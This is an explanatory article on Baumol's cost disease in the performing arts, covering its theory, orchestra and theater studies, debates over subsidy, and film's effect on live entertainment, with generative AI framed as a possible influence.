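# Generative AI and the Cost Disease in the Arts

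## What is the cost disease, and why does it matter for arts funding?

The cost disease is the tendency of certain services to grow more expensive relative to everything else, because their productivity (output per hour of work) rises slowly while their wages must keep up with wages elsewhere. Live music, theater and dance are the standard examples. A string quartet needs four players today, as it did two centuries ago, but the players now expect a modern income. William Baumol and William Bowen, economists at Princeton, set out the idea in a 1965 article and a 1966 book. Economists have since applied it to schools, hospitals and city governments. In the arts, it has been a main argument for public subsidy for about sixty years.

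Generative AI, software that produces text, images, music and video on request, could ease the cost disease or make it worse. It may hold costs down by saving hours of work inside a theater or an orchestra. It may also raise productivity, and with it pay, much faster in the rest of the economy than on stage, and this kind of gap in productivity growth causes the disease. Weighing the two effects requires a close look at the original argument, partly because many of the conclusions people in arts policy draw from it do not follow.

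### Baumol and Bowen's argument

John D. Rockefeller III and August Heckscher, who directed a research foundation, the Twentieth Century Fund, commissioned the study because they wanted the United States to do more for the arts and wanted serious economics to support their case. In an interview quoted in a tribute on the economics site VoxEU, Baumol recalled agreeing on condition that Bowen, then a young assistant professor, join him. The two gathered statistics on the budgets of performing companies. Then, at four one morning, Baumol woke up knowing why the costs were rising and wrote down a few notes.

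In their 1965 article, reprinted in a later collection as Baumol and Bowen (1975), Baumol and Bowen asked whether performing companies were short of money because of historical accident, mismanagement or poor institutions, or because of something fundamental in the economic order. They concluded that it was the last. When their book came out, Time magazine reported that they considered bungling managers, featherbedding unions and overpriced stars only peripheral.

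The cost disease argument starts with a car factory, where better machines and methods let each worker make more cars per hour every year. Baumol and Bowen's *Performing Arts* (1966) reports that output per hour across the American economy had been rising by roughly 2 percent a year for half a century. Heilbrun and Gray (2001), in *Productivity lag and the financial problem of the arts*, give 2 to 3 percent for most of the twentieth century. When output per hour rises, the factory can raise hourly pay by the same percentage without increasing the labor cost of each car.

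Pay in the theater then has to follow, because it affects which careers people choose. Michael Rushton, in *B is for Baumol & Bowen*, an essay on arts economics, describes that choice as a balance between the effort of qualifying for a job and the pay and conditions it offers. If pay and conditions lag for long enough, recruits go elsewhere. The economist Peter Albin reached the same conclusion in his review of *Performing Arts*, arguing that either someone finances the rising salaries or live performance declines for lack of talent. The argument holds even if actors earn less than engineers, because it only requires pay in the two occupations to grow at about the same rate over the long run.

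On stage, meanwhile, output per performer stays the same. New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)* quotes two examples from the book: Richard II takes as long to tell his sad stories as he did at the Globe, and a 45-minute Schubert quartet takes three hours of human work. In *Symphony Orchestra Economics*, an interview some thirty years after the book, Baumol said that a half-hour Haydn symphony for 30 musicians still takes 15 hours of labor, as it did in the eighteenth century, while the labor needed to make a car falls by more than 3 percent a year. A wage increase that a factory can offset with higher productivity therefore adds directly to the cost of a concert.

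*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967), published a year after the book, gives Baumol's fullest explanation of why an orchestra can't save labor as a factory does. It separates activities in which labor is only an instrument from those in which labor is, for practical purposes, the product. Someone who buys an air conditioner neither knows nor cares how many hours of work went into it, so engineers can reduce those hours without the buyer noticing. Someone who buys a ticket to a horn quintet is paying for five people to play for half an hour, and critics and audience alike would be alarmed at an attempt to use less labor. Baumol called this distinction a matter of degree. Jet travel saves a visiting lecturer's time, and the mass media had already created close substitutes for live performance with spectacular productivity.

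The same division exists within any arts organization. Some of its work is live labor, such as playing, acting, dancing and running the stage, which people must do in rehearsal or in front of an audience. The rest is supporting work that the audience does not come to see, such as marketing, administration, translation and much of the design. Baumol's reasoning applies fully only to live labor.

### The rule

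The labor cost of one unit of anything is the hourly wage divided by the output per hour. Put in growth rates, and to a close approximation:

growth of unit labor cost = growth of wages − growth of productivity

In Baumol's example, wages and productivity in manufacturing both rise 2 percent a year, so unit labor costs there do not rise. If wages in the arts also rise 2 percent a year while productivity stays the same, unit labor costs in the arts rise 2 percent a year and double in 35 years.

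Baumol also expressed the cost disease as a model with two sectors. Each worker always produces $a$ units in the stagnant sector, while output per worker in the progressive sector is $be^{rt}$, which grows at the rate $r$. Both sectors pay the same wage, $We^{rt}$. Unit cost is the wage divided by output per worker, so it stays at $W/b$ in the progressive sector but rises without limit in the stagnant sector, where it is $We^{rt}/a$. The ratio of stagnant to progressive unit cost is $(b/a)e^{rt}$, which does not depend on the wage. General inflation and union bargaining power therefore make no difference to the relative cost, provided the two sectors pay alike. The relative cost rises because productivity grows faster in the progressive sector. Heilbrun and Gray describe industries such as the live performing arts as suffering from "productivity lag", which can be measured as productivity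 growth in the whole economy minus productivity growth in the arts.

*The Baumol Effect* (2019), by the economist Alex Tabarrok in Marginal Revolution, illustrates the cost disease with Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14, which takes four people 40 minutes to play, or about 2.66 hours of work. In 1826, when Beethoven wrote it, an average American production worker earned $1.14 an hour after adjustment for inflation, so those hours were worth $3.02. By 2010 the wage was $26.44 and the same hours were worth $70.33, about 23 times as much. That is an increase of only about 1.7 percent a year. The effect in any one season is small, which is one reason managers tend to blame a deficit on that season's decisions.

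The cost disease comes from slow productivity growth, so a one-time saving does not cure it. Rushton imagines a theater that decides to stage only plays with one or two actors. Its costs drop at once, but then those actors' pay rises just as the larger cast's pay did. Baumol similarly told orchestra managers that they could find ways to be more productive, but the disease would continue as long as their productivity grew more slowly than that of telecommunications or computer makers.

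### One theater over ten years

A hypothetical theater spends $10m a year, with $6m going to live labor, $2.5m to supporting work and $1.5m to buildings and materials. It earns $5m from audiences through tickets and other sales. The remaining $5m is its earnings gap, the difference between an arts organization's costs and what it earns from audiences. Subsidy, gifts or endowment income must fill that gap.

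Suppose the theater operates for ten more years with the same staff and the same number of performances. Real wages rise 2 percent a year, as in Baumol's example, but the staff become no more productive. The theater's earnings rise 1 percent a year, while buildings and materials cost the same as now. All sums are in today's dollars, so they exclude inflation.

| Illustration, $m in today's money | Now | After ten years |
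|---|---|---|
| Live labor | 6.00 | 7.31 |
| Supporting work | 2.50 | 3.05 |
| Buildings and materials | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Total costs | 10.00 | 11.86 |
| Earnings from audiences | 5.00 | 5.52 |
| Earnings gap | 5.00 | 6.34 |

Costs have gone up by 19 percent and the gap by 27 percent. The gap grows faster because earnings grow more slowly than costs. To keep the gap at $5m, the theater would have to raise its earnings by about 3.2 percent a year in real terms, much faster than its audience's pay is rising.

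The result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that supporting work gains nothing in productivity, which was never quite true and which AI makes much less plausible. The second is that earnings rise only 1 percent a year. The cost disease predicts what happens to costs, but it does not by itself predict that the gap will widen as a share of the budget, because a theater can charge more and people with higher pay can spend more. If earnings also rose 2 percent a year, the gap would reach $5.77m but would be a slightly smaller share of costs than at the start. Baumol and Bowen had a reason to expect slower growth in earnings. In their data, as Albin summarized it, Americans spent more in total on live performance as they grew richer, but less out of each additional dollar. Albin thought this was the weakest part of the book because Baumol and Bowen did not explain why people with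 more money failed to turn to something so desirable. Later economists have tested whether real organizations followed the predicted path, and some, including Tyler Cowen, dispute much of the diagnosis.

According to Time magazine's account of the book, the performing arts outside Broadway were running a deficit of about $25m a year, and it was growing by 6 to 8 percent a year, fast enough to double by 1975. The invented theater's gap grows by 2.4 percent a year, but its figures leave out inflation and any expansion of its program.

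### From rising costs to rising subsidy

Suppose the invented theater's funders give it $5m a year in constant dollars for the whole decade. In the tenth year it is $1.34m short, or 11 percent of its costs. A grant that only keeps up with inflation covers a shrinking share of this theater's costs. The figures in the table above are therefore enough to show how cost disease creates a need for growing subsidy.

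Baumol described in 1967 what happens if nobody fills the gap. In his model, if people keep spending the same share of their money on each sector, the stagnant sector's output falls toward zero relative to the other's. Services that people cannot easily do without, such as college education, survive and take up a growing share of income. Others shrink to a small luxury trade, as hand-worked furniture had done, or are left to amateurs, and he worried about the quality of what amateurs could offer. He thought the theater might have to leave the market and depend on voluntary public support. He later argued that in the long run an orchestra can escape the disease only by replacing professionals with amateurs or by steadily cutting players.

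Heckscher, who had commissioned the study, called for much more government funding in his foreword to the book. According to Time, governments at all levels then supplied less than 4 percent of the support that performing companies received, and private and corporate donors gave the rest. Heckscher called the annual federal appropriation of $8.5m disproportionately low and wanted it at least doubled within five years. Albin agreed that the money would increasingly have to come from the public, and added that the sums were negligible by the standards of national economic policy. Besharov (2003), in *The Outbreak of the Cost Disease*, a history of the episode, credits Baumol and Bowen with laying the foundation of a new field, the economics of the arts, and with providing arguments for public support.

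Rushton, however, does not think a rising cost justifies a subsidy, as he wrote in a notice for ArtsJournal when Baumol died in 2017. Barbers and plumbers have the cost disease too. A haircut takes about as long as it ever did, and barbers' pay has risen with everyone else's, but nobody suggests that the state should help pay for haircuts. Barbers raise their prices and offer something people still want to buy. Rushton also gives an example from the arts. When he was a teenager, his ordinary public high school in Canada hired good live bands for four or five dances a year. The bands later became too expensive for the students, and disc jockeys replaced them. This was the effect Baumol had predicted, but it led to no movement to subsidize school dances.

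On this view, the cost disease alone does not justify a subsidy. The usual justification is that the arts are partly a public good because they benefit people who never buy a ticket, so ticket sales alone would fund too little of them. If a subsidy is justified on such grounds, the cost disease affects how large it should be, since support meant to fund the same performances every year will have to grow.

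This objection to the popular argument seems right, but it does not really apply to Baumol and Bowen, who made the case for public money separately. In a chapter also included in the 1975 collection, Baumol and Bowen (1975) rejected the argument that America should pay because other countries do, or because it already subsidized shipping and farming. They pointed out that other countries might be setting a bad example, and that nobody had shown the farm subsidies were justified either. They turned instead to equal access, the education of children, and the idea of a mixed commodity, which serves both its buyer and the public. They were cautious even about these arguments, observing in the book that nobody had tested the factual claim that early exposure instills a taste for the arts.

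Even when the public benefit is real, a rising relative cost can be a reason to buy less, a difficulty that Rushton's version passes over quickly. If a performance does the public as much good as it did thirty years ago, but funding it now means giving up twice as many vaccinations or bus routes, a careful treasury might fund fewer performances. A growing subsidy is justified only if the public value of live culture also grows, roughly in step with its cost. That may well happen, since people who have plenty of manufactured goods may care more about the rest of life, but the cost disease doesn't show that it will. Albin wrote in his review of the book that someone can always propose a more pressing use for the money, such as slum clearance or cancer research, and he expected non-economic values to settle the matter.

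### Can a richer society pay?

Baumol became more optimistic over the years. In 1967 he warned that unbalanced growth threatened to destroy many of the activities that enrich life. In his 2012 book, *The Cost Disease*, he wrote that society could have all of these activities, including more orchestral performances. He traced the change to a note from the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson. He recalled in Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, that she did not dispute the cost disease but pointed out that if productivity is rising almost everywhere, even at different rates, then almost everything takes fewer hours of human work to produce, and those hours are its real cost to humanity. Baumol wrote back to agree, but later admitted that he had not seen at the time how much followed from her point.

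In Tabarrok's example, paying the four players in a quartet took 2.66 hours of work at the average production wage in both 1826 and 2010. The price rose 23-fold, but the quartet became no harder to afford. An hour of work now buys much more of everything else, so a listener who chooses the concert gives up more goods, such as cars or clothes, than a listener in 1826 did. Tabarrok therefore calls the disease "a blessing" and thinks costs rise in a stagnant sector because of productivity growth in the progressive ones. If productivity growth stopped everywhere, the cost disease would stop too, but Baumol remarked that this would be the only good news.

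In one of Baumol's examples, health care spending continues to grow at recent rates and rises from 15 percent of the average person's income in 2005 to 62 percent in 2105. If incomes grew by 2 percent a year over that century, the remaining 38 percent would still buy about three times as much as the other 85 percent did in 2005.

The same holds for the invented theater. If its funders gave a constant share of their income, and their income rose with wages, their grant would grow from $5m to about $6.1m in ten years. The theater would then be short by $0.24m, compared with $1.34m under a fixed grant, and it would have no shortfall if its earnings had also kept up with wages. Eastman School of Music's *Baumol's common cold*, a post for orchestra musicians, applies this reasoning to American orchestras, which depend largely on gifts. It argues that donors' means grow with the wealth of society,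 so a growing dependence on donors is not in itself a problem. The post instead treats the real questions as whether audiences will still want professional orchestras and whether the likely donors will be rich enough.

This refutes the claim that live performance is doomed and makes the 1966 case for subsidy much less urgent. But a society that can afford its theaters may still choose not to pay for them, and in Baumol's 1967 model a society could grow steadily richer and still give them up. The cost disease also falls hardest on poorer people, according to *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, a 2023 article on rising income inequality, because prices follow average pay even for people whose own pay lags behind it. A ticket that costs the same share of a typical wage as it did a generation ago costs a larger share of a wage that has stood still. Baumol expected that some of the funding for services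 like these would have to pass through government agencies, "with all the political problems that entails."

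## Did the arts suffer from the cost disease before generative AI?

Economists have used financial accounts to test whether Baumol and Bowen were right about output, pay and the cost of each performance, and whether the earnings gap then took up a growing share of the budget. They have mostly studied orchestras, which report detailed figures to a trade association, and public theaters in Europe. Costs rose, but the cost disease accounts for only part of the increase. The earnings gap widened in some periods and samples and held steady in others.

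### Orchestras compared with factories

In 1974 a Ford Foundation report projected that performing companies' expenses would grow by 7.1 percent a year through 1980 and their earned income by 4.2 percent. Private giving would have to grow by 11.8 percent a year to keep the companies in the same condition. Felton (1994), in *Evidence of the Existence of the Cost Disease in the Performing Arts*, recalled this forecast and then examined 25 large American orchestras between the 1971/72 and 1991/92 seasons.

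She measured an orchestra's output by the number of performances the full orchestra gave. To calculate productivity, she divided that number by player-weeks, the number of players multiplied by the weeks their contracts covered. She rejected attendance as a measure of output because it reflects demand. If slow productivity growth raises ticket prices and the higher prices keep people away, counting listeners makes productivity look even worse. She rejected spending because rising costs would then count as rising output.

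| 25 US orchestras, change over each period | 1972–78 | 1979–86 | 1986–92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performances | −2.1% | +0.8% | +26.2% |
| Paid weeks | +9.9% | +2.8% | −0.2% |
| Productivity growth minus that of manufacturing | −22.8 points | −20.9 points | +7.2 points |
| Real labor cost per performance | +21% | +24% | −13% |
| Real ticket price | +16.0% | +28.7% | +56.5% |

The table omits the year from 1978 to 1979, when the method of counting performances seems to have changed. The labor cost figures are Felton's yearly totals for players' pay divided by the number of performances.

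For the first 14 years, orchestras behaved as Baumol had predicted. Their productivity fell or stood still while that of factories grew, and each performance cost more. After 1986, the same number of players, with the same number of paid weeks, gave a quarter more performances, and the labor cost of each one fell. Felton concluded that orchestras suffer from the cost disease when their productivity lags, but that they can raise it, for instance by touring more and adding summer concerts. She left open how long they could keep raising it before the players ran out of time. The limit can't have been far off, since the average contract had already grown from about 44 paid weeks a year to 50.

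The extra performances did not bring in extra listeners. Total attendance fell 25 percent, from a peak of 12.5 million in 1986 to 9.4 million in 1992, while the number of performances rose 26 percent. Players' pay per person attending rose 46 percent over those six years. Felton warned against using cost per listener to diagnose the cost disease, because attendance also depends on ticket prices and incomes. That is a good reason to leave it out of a productivity measure, but orchestras still have to cover the higher cost per listener.

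Pay did not follow the model either. Baumol assumed that wages in the two sectors rise together, but over the two decades real pay rose 38.7 percent per player-week and only 10 percent per factory worker. Felton thought this should make the disease worse, but it seems better to treat it as a separate cause of rising costs. Between 1979 and 1986, labor cost per performance rose 24 percent. Felton calculated that it would have risen only about 7 percent if the players had received the same raises as factory workers. The cost disease explains that 7 percent, and something else must explain the rest, unless factory workers are the wrong comparison for musicians.

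Meanwhile, the average real ticket price rose from $6.52 to $15.87. Felton estimated the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in demand when the price rises by one percent, at −0.85 for all concerts. A 10 percent price rise therefore lost about 8.5 percent of the audience and raised ticket revenue by only about 1 percent. Subscribers were much less sensitive to price, with an elasticity of −0.24. The income elasticity, the percentage change in demand when incomes rise by one percent, was 1.4 for all concerts and 0.82 for subscription concerts. The 1.4 estimate is encouraging for orchestras because it means that demand grows faster than income, the opposite of what Baumol and Bowen had expected. But Felton had only 21 yearly observations, and prices and incomes both rose in most of those years, so the estimate deserves some caution.

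The growing gap that the Ford Foundation had feared did not appear in these orchestras. Their real expenses rose by 120.5 percent and their real revenues by 121.3 percent. Earned income rose from 64.0 to 65.5 percent of revenue. Government support barely grew in real terms, but private gifts rose 159 percent and made up the difference.

Other economists also found that orchestras could adapt. Luksetich's survey of this research, *Orchestras*, cites a 1991 master's thesis in which Joseph Volpe found that the gap was shrinking for orchestras of every size. It also quotes David Throsby's 1994 judgment that the cost disease would keep causing difficulties but was "unlikely to be terminal".

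Luksetich also describes a rival explanation of why orchestras need donations. Henry Hansmann argued in 1981 that an orchestra has high fixed costs and a small audience, so no single ticket price will cover its costs. It keeps prices low and relies on its keener listeners to donate. Mark Lange and Luksetich later found that the largest orchestras charged less than they could have and received more donations as a result, though not enough to make up for the lost ticket sales. Some of the earnings gap therefore came from pricing decisions, and would have existed even if productivity on stage had grown as fast as it did in factories.

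### Recessions or a long-run trend

Felton's figures end in 1992, and by the early 2000s orchestra managers were worried again. Sandow (2008), in *Defending Flanagan*, recounts that the head of one of the country's largest orchestras called a meeting about "structural deficits", which arise when expenses outgrow income over the long run. A group of managers, musicians and board members, the Elephant Task Force, then produced bleak projections that shocked Sandow more than anything he could remember from his years in the business. The Andrew W. Mellon Foundation paid Robert Flanagan, a labor economist at Stanford, to check whether the task force was right.

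Flanagan's sample included all 63 orchestras that ranked among the 50 largest in the country for at least two seasons between 1987-88 and 2003-04 (Murphy, 2008). He later extended the data to 2005 for a book, *The Perilous Life of Symphony Orchestras*. Recessions cut ticket sales and donations but hardly change the cost of performing, so a gap between income and costs that widens in a recession is weak evidence of a permanent problem. To separate the cost disease from the business cycle, Flanagan used statistical models to control for general economic conditions and examined the trend that remained.

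He found that for most orchestras, the trend increase in real performance expenses was two to four times that in real performance income. Excluding money from endowments, 46 of the 63 ran deficits on average. The vast majority could not have covered their performance costs even by filling every seat at every concert.

The International Conference of Symphony and Opera Musicians (ICSOM), which represents players in the larger American orchestras, criticized Flanagan's study. It pointed out that only 32 of the 63 orchestras had supplied figures for all 17 years, and that the orchestras' trade association and the unions had failed for years to agree on how to reconcile different ways of reporting the accounts. It also noted that Flanagan's summary reported a modest improvement in orchestras' overall surplus or deficit once the effects of the business cycle were removed.

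The earnings gap grew, but donors and endowments more than filled it. According to Sandow, the biggest orchestras thought in 1969 that they were going out of business, and in 1972 the consultants McKinsey concluded that the federal government would have to pay a quarter of every orchestra's budget. It never did, and the orchestras survived by building the fundraising departments they have now, which an orchestra in 1937 did not have. The cost disease turned them into organizations that spend a good deal of their effort asking for money.

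Earned income shows the same pattern over a longer period, although the figures from different sources aren't fully consistent. According to Sandow, ticket sales covered 85 percent of orchestra budgets in the 1930s, 58 percent in 1962 and 47 percent in 1972. Stanford GSB's *No Easy Remedy for Symphony Orchestra “Cost Disease”* (2012) puts performance revenue at 60 percent in 1940 and 41 percent in the 2005-06 season. Felton's figure for earned income in 1972, 64 percent, is well above Sandow's, probably because she studied only the largest orchestras and counted more kinds of income as earned. Blumhofer, in *The Precarious Existence of Symphony Orchestras*, a review of Flanagan's book, gives 37 percent for the average American orchestra in 2005 and 28 percent in Australia, where governments pay much more. The pattern continued after the 2008 recession. KERA's *Fort Worth Symphony May Be The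 New Normal For Orchestras Today* (2016) reports that donations had passed their pre-recession level and fewer orchestras were in deficit, but that most orchestra revenue no longer came from tickets.

Iyengar, in *Taking Note*, reports Flanagan's evidence that in most years musicians' pay responded to private donations but not to whether their orchestra was in financial balance. This conflicts with the simple version of the cost disease, in which the outside labor market sets performers' pay. If Flanagan is right, some of the gifts that were supposed to close the gap went into higher pay and opened it again. This may also explain part of the growth in orchestra pay beyond factory pay that Felton had found. A consultant who spoke to Sandow thought instead that musicians' pay had risen no faster than that of other highly trained professions. In that case the outside market was still setting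 it, through the pay of doctors and professors rather than factory workers, and donors were only paying the market rate rather than making orchestras more expensive.

Flanagan also found a kind of waste that Baumol and Bowen had thought peripheral. Some orchestras earned investment returns as much as 10 percentage points lower than others that took the same risk. The larger half of the orchestras in his sample raised only 51 cents for each extra dollar they spent on fundraising, while the smaller half raised $1.96. Sandow's consultant disputed the fundraising result, and Flanagan's method could miss gifts that arrive long after the campaign. Even if the result is right, fixing the problem would lower costs only once. Flanagan made the same point about charging more for the best seats. This raises revenue, but once the hall is full and the new prices are in place, revenue grows further only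 if prices keep rising.

### Why German theaters lost 8 percent

Performances per week and income per concert can't show whether a theater became less productive because wages rose, it was poorly managed or it was too small. Last and Wetzel (2010), in *Baumol’s Cost-Disease, Efficiency, and Productivity in the Performing Arts*, tried to separate these causes for German public theaters from the 1991/92 season to 2005/06. They kept 126 of 174 theaters after removing outliers and those with fewer than four seasons of data.

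Their measure of output is the number of tickets a theater offers, sold or not: performances multiplied by seats. Their measure of input is money, adjusted for inflation, in three parts: pay for artists, pay for administrative and technical staff, and operating expenses. Imagine a chart with a theater's spending along the bottom and the tickets it offers up the side. The theaters that offer a given number of tickets for the least money trace out a curve, the frontier. Last and Wetzel estimated that frontier statistically, allowing for luck and for lasting differences between theaters, and then split each change in productivity into three parts:

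productivity change = technology change + efficiency change + scale change

Technology change is a movement of the frontier itself, so that even the best theaters need more or less money for the same seats. Efficiency change is a theater's movement toward the frontier or away from it. Scale change comes from growing or shrinking, which alters how many tickets each euro buys. Over the 14 years, with small rounding differences, the average theater's result was:

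−7.7% = −5.0% − 0.25% − 2.4%

The word "technology" is misleading here because Last and Wetzel measure inputs in money. A rise in real wages that labor savings don't offset shifts the frontier backward and looks like technical decline, even if theaters are no worse at putting on plays. Last and Wetzel read the 5 percent decline in German theaters as the cost disease, which got worse in each of the 14 years. The efficiency term is close to zero, so badly run theaters were neither catching up nor falling further behind.

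The effect is small. Five percent in 14 years is less than 0.4 percent a year, while Baumol's textbook orchestra becomes 2 percent more expensive each year. If the invented theater kept its program the same size and its costs grew at the German rate, they would reach about $10.4m after ten years instead of $11.86m. Either German pay grew slowly in this period or the theaters saved some labor, but a measure that adds up money can't show which.

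The finding on scale is more useful to a manager. Almost every theater in the sample could have lowered its cost per ticket offered by growing. The typical theater could offer 10 percent more tickets for only about 1.2 percent more money, because another night of an existing production costs little compared with mounting a new one. In the mid-1990s the theaters grew, and the savings from growth outweighed the rise in wages. After 1996/97 they shrank, probably because of government budget cuts, and the cost per seat rose. A funder who responds to the cost disease by cutting grants can therefore push the cost per seat even higher. However, the measure counts empty seats, and when Felton's orchestras raised their output by playing more often, their audiences got smaller.

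Last and Wetzel also found that a theater with 1 percent more subsidy spent about 0.6 percent more to offer the same number of tickets. This doesn't prove that subsidy causes waste. The average theater in the sample received €13m in subsidy and spent about €14.2m, so the two amounts were bound to move together. Better-funded theaters may also have spent the money on better productions, which the number of tickets doesn't measure.

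A smaller Spanish study gave a less clear answer. Last and Wetzel describe work by Francisco Marco-Serrano (2006), who compared theaters in a regional network in Valencia with the network's best performers between 1995 and 1999. Efficiency fell, mainly because theaters used their resources less well, while the effect of their size stayed about the same. The network was adding theaters throughout the period, so the decline may reflect the newcomers' inexperience. Five seasons are also too few to show the cost disease, which develops over decades.

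### Higher prices or a bigger appetite?

Spending alone doesn't show whether the arts have the cost disease, because spending is price multiplied by quantity. If a country spends twice as much on live music as it did thirty years ago, each concert may have become more expensive, or people may have become richer and want more concerts or better ones. Rising productivity in manufacturing would produce both effects, because it raises the wage that musicians can earn elsewhere and the income of the people who buy tickets.

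Rising prices lead people to buy less of the expensive thing, or at least economize on it, while rising incomes lead them to buy more. Chen and Moul (2014), in *Disease or Utopia?*, applied this idea to American schools, where quantity is easy to measure as the number of teachers per pupil. They found that higher productivity in manufacturing reduced this ratio. Schools facing a higher price for teachers employed fewer of them, as Baumol's account implies and a growing taste for education would not. The result shows that the price effect was stronger than the income effect in schools, though the income effect may still have been present. Arts organizations may differ from schools, whose staffing depends on public budgets.

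Felton's table allows a rough version of the same calculation for orchestras. The 25 orchestras' real spending on players grew by 64 percent over the two decades. They paid for 18 percent more player-weeks, mostly because contracts got longer, and paid 39 percent more for each week. The extra weeks account for about a third of the growth in spending. Raises that matched those in manufacturing, which are the cost disease in its strict form, account for roughly a fifth, and raises beyond that account for nearly half. So, unlike the schools, the orchestras bought more labor as it became more expensive, which looks more like a richer society wanting more orchestral music than a society priced out of it. This calculation covers only one group of successful orchestras over one period, so it can't settle the matter. German theaters, by contrast, shrank after 1997.

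The rest of the budget grew even faster than the players' pay. Total real expenses rose by 120.5 percent, so everything other than players' pay must have more than doubled. That includes the fundraising and marketing departments Sandow mentions, along with guest soloists, halls and travel. The cost disease can explain some of this growth, since office workers also need raises. But an explanation based only on how many players a symphony requires leaves out most of the increase.

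Economists have had much the same argument about schools and hospitals. In a 2019 book, Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok concluded that the price of education and health care rose mainly because teachers, doctors and nurses became more expensive, and secondarily because society hired more of them. Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, accepted their facts but argued that heavy government spending raises demand for these workers, while licensing rules stop cheaper workers from taking over some of their tasks. Helland and Tabarrok had already argued that an unchanged rule can't explain a rising price. Caplan replied that a rent ceiling set far above the market rent in 1960 has no effect then but can cause a severe shortage decades later, even if the rule never changes. He doubted that the Baumol effect explains even half of the increase in education and health care prices.

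Caplan offered an argument without an estimate, but part of it fits the arts fairly well. Flanagan's link between donations and pay is the kind of evidence that would support it. Extra demand can hold pay up for decades only if something stops newcomers from undercutting existing workers. In large American orchestras, union contracts do this by setting wages and hours for all the musicians.

### Cowen's objection

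All these tests follow Baumol in counting every performance as the same unit of output, which the economist Tyler Cowen does not accept. In 1996 the Journal of Cultural Economics published Cowen's comment *Why I do not believe in the cost-disease* directly after Baumol's *Children of performing arts, the economic dilemma*, which dealt with the costs of health care and education. In *Do Artists Suffer from a Cost-Disease?*, published the same year, Cowen and Grier (1996) considered the choice facing someone deciding whether to become an artist. They argued that a growing market economy probably strengthens the incentive to create art.

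Their main reason is that artists raise their productivity by having new ideas, as everyone else does. A car factory becomes more productive because somebody thinks of a better machine, not because its workers move faster. A playwright who finds a better story gives an audience more for the same two hours of acting. Counting performances misses that gain, as well as changes in the repertoire. Peacock (1985), in *The Cost Disease*, had already observed that composers and playwrights whose work is too expensive to stage can write for fewer people, and that a smaller cast need not mean a worse play. Felton repeated his point that an orchestra that replaces Wagner with Baroque music, which needs fewer players, has not necessarily lowered its standards. She was much more worried about the small orchestras that were cutting players and paid weeks to balance their budgets, because they lost rehearsal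 time and could no longer play late Romantic music well.

Cowen and Grier's second claim is that the arts are not always labor-intensive. This is plainly true of some arts but doubtful for the ones in the tests. Pay made up more than 80 percent of the German theaters' costs, although only about half of the budget went to artists. In his comment, Cowen adds that recording has greatly increased the number of people who hear an hour of a musician's work, since listeners can play one afternoon's performance for years.

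Baumol always maintained that live performance suffers from the cost disease. In *Symphony Orchestra Economics*, an interviewer asked him whether this was still true of a large modern organization with a hundred musicians, an office staff and volunteers. He replied that all the evidence he had seen showed the disease continuing, and affecting orchestras as much as string quartets. His model also implies a reply to the point about ideas. A better play raises what an evening is worth, but the same cast will need another raise next year. To escape the disease, playwrights would have to improve plays every year as fast as engineers improve factories, since smaller casts save money only once.

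Much of the disagreement is about what counts as output. If output is a live performance with a fixed number of performers, Baumol is right, and the evidence from orchestras and public theaters mostly supports him on cost per performance, although the disease was milder than he feared and was not the only source of cost pressure. His argument best fits symphony orchestras, opera, ballet and classical drama, because the score or script sets the number of performers and the audience comes for works that already exist. Cowen's argument fits arts in which most of the value is in the creator's idea and copies cost little to make, such as novels, films, recorded songs and much of popular music. New plays and stand-up comedy fall in between, since the ideas can improve every year but someone still has to perform them live. Museums also fall in between, since paintings need no performers but museums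 have to pay guards, conservators and teachers wages that follow everyone else's.

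## What did recording, film and broadcasting do to live performance?

Cowen points out that one afternoon's playing, once recorded, can reach listeners for years. His point also applies to film and broadcasting. Each gave audiences a cheap alternative to a seat in a theater, and economists have measured some of what followed. Their work is the best available evidence of how live performance fares when entertainment made elsewhere costs almost nothing.

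### One performance, thousands of venues

At nineteen, Charlie Chaplin played three London music halls a night, the most any entertainer could fit in, with a private bus rushing the company from one to the next. Barely five years later, he was appearing in thousands of cinemas on the same evening. *Time and Productivity Growth in Services* (Bakker, 2009) uses his story to explain how film raised productivity. Chaplin's pay rose from $150 a week in 1913 to $10,000 in 1916, the highest of any performer in the world, but even that was a tiny part of the gain.

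In *How Motion Pictures Industrialized Entertainment*, Bakker (2012) measured the output of American entertainment in spectator-hours, counting one person watching a stage or a screen for one hour as one spectator-hour. An hour of work in the industry produced 1.3 spectator-hours in 1900 and 19.5 in 1938. The average worker had to work more than two hours to pay for an hour of entertainment in 1900, compared with about ten minutes in 1938. Bakker found that productivity grew faster in entertainment over those years than in any manufacturing industry. Some of the figures for 1900 are estimates from indirect evidence, but the increase is about fifteenfold, so even sizable errors would still leave a large gain.

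This result depends on treating an hour at the cinema and an hour at the theater as the same product. Baumol and Bowen treated film and theater as separate markets, which made sense in the 1960s but less so before 1940, when the two competed for the same customers. In Boston in 1909, an opera ticket cost $2 and moving pictures cost ten cents. Cinemas had half of the city's entertainment capacity but took only a sixth of the money. Film first drove out the companies that toured small towns, and after 1927 talking pictures drove out much of Broadway. Just before sound arrived, Americans spent $1.33 a head on theater and $3.59 on movies. By 1938 they spent $0.45 on theater and $5.11 on movies.

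The output of live entertainment fell by 1.24 percent a year between 1900 and 1938, or by more than a third in all. The live entertainment that survived was either heavily subsidized or an expensive night out in a big city, and it lasted because it differed from film. Baumol and Bowen were therefore studying what remained after competition had closed most of the live trade. They also excluded vaudeville and burlesque, which had been a large part of that trade.

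Reaching more people lowers the cost per spectator, but it weakens the cost disease only while the audience keeps growing. Suppose the invented theater sells 500,000 spectator-hours a year, so its $10m budget comes to $20 per spectator-hour. It then spends another $0.5m on filming its productions and sells 500,000 more spectator-hours online, which lowers the cost to $10.50. If the audience stays that size and wages rise as before, the cost per spectator-hour goes up by 19 percent over the next ten years, the same as without the films. To hold it at $10.50, the total audience would have to grow by about 1.7 percent a year. Film's audience grew much faster than this for decades, with the average American watching about eighteen times as much entertainment in 1938 as in 1900.

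Film also uses live labor, in front of the camera and behind it. In *The Arts in the "New Economy"*, Baumol (2006) pointed out that the mass media are not generally immune from the cost disease. As machines make some parts of the work cheaper, the handicraft parts take up more and more of the budget until they determine how fast the total rises, which Baumol called asymptotic stagnancy. A film studio can copy a movie for almost nothing, so its costs are mostly for actors, crews and publicity, and these rise much as a theater's costs do.

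### The musicians in the pit

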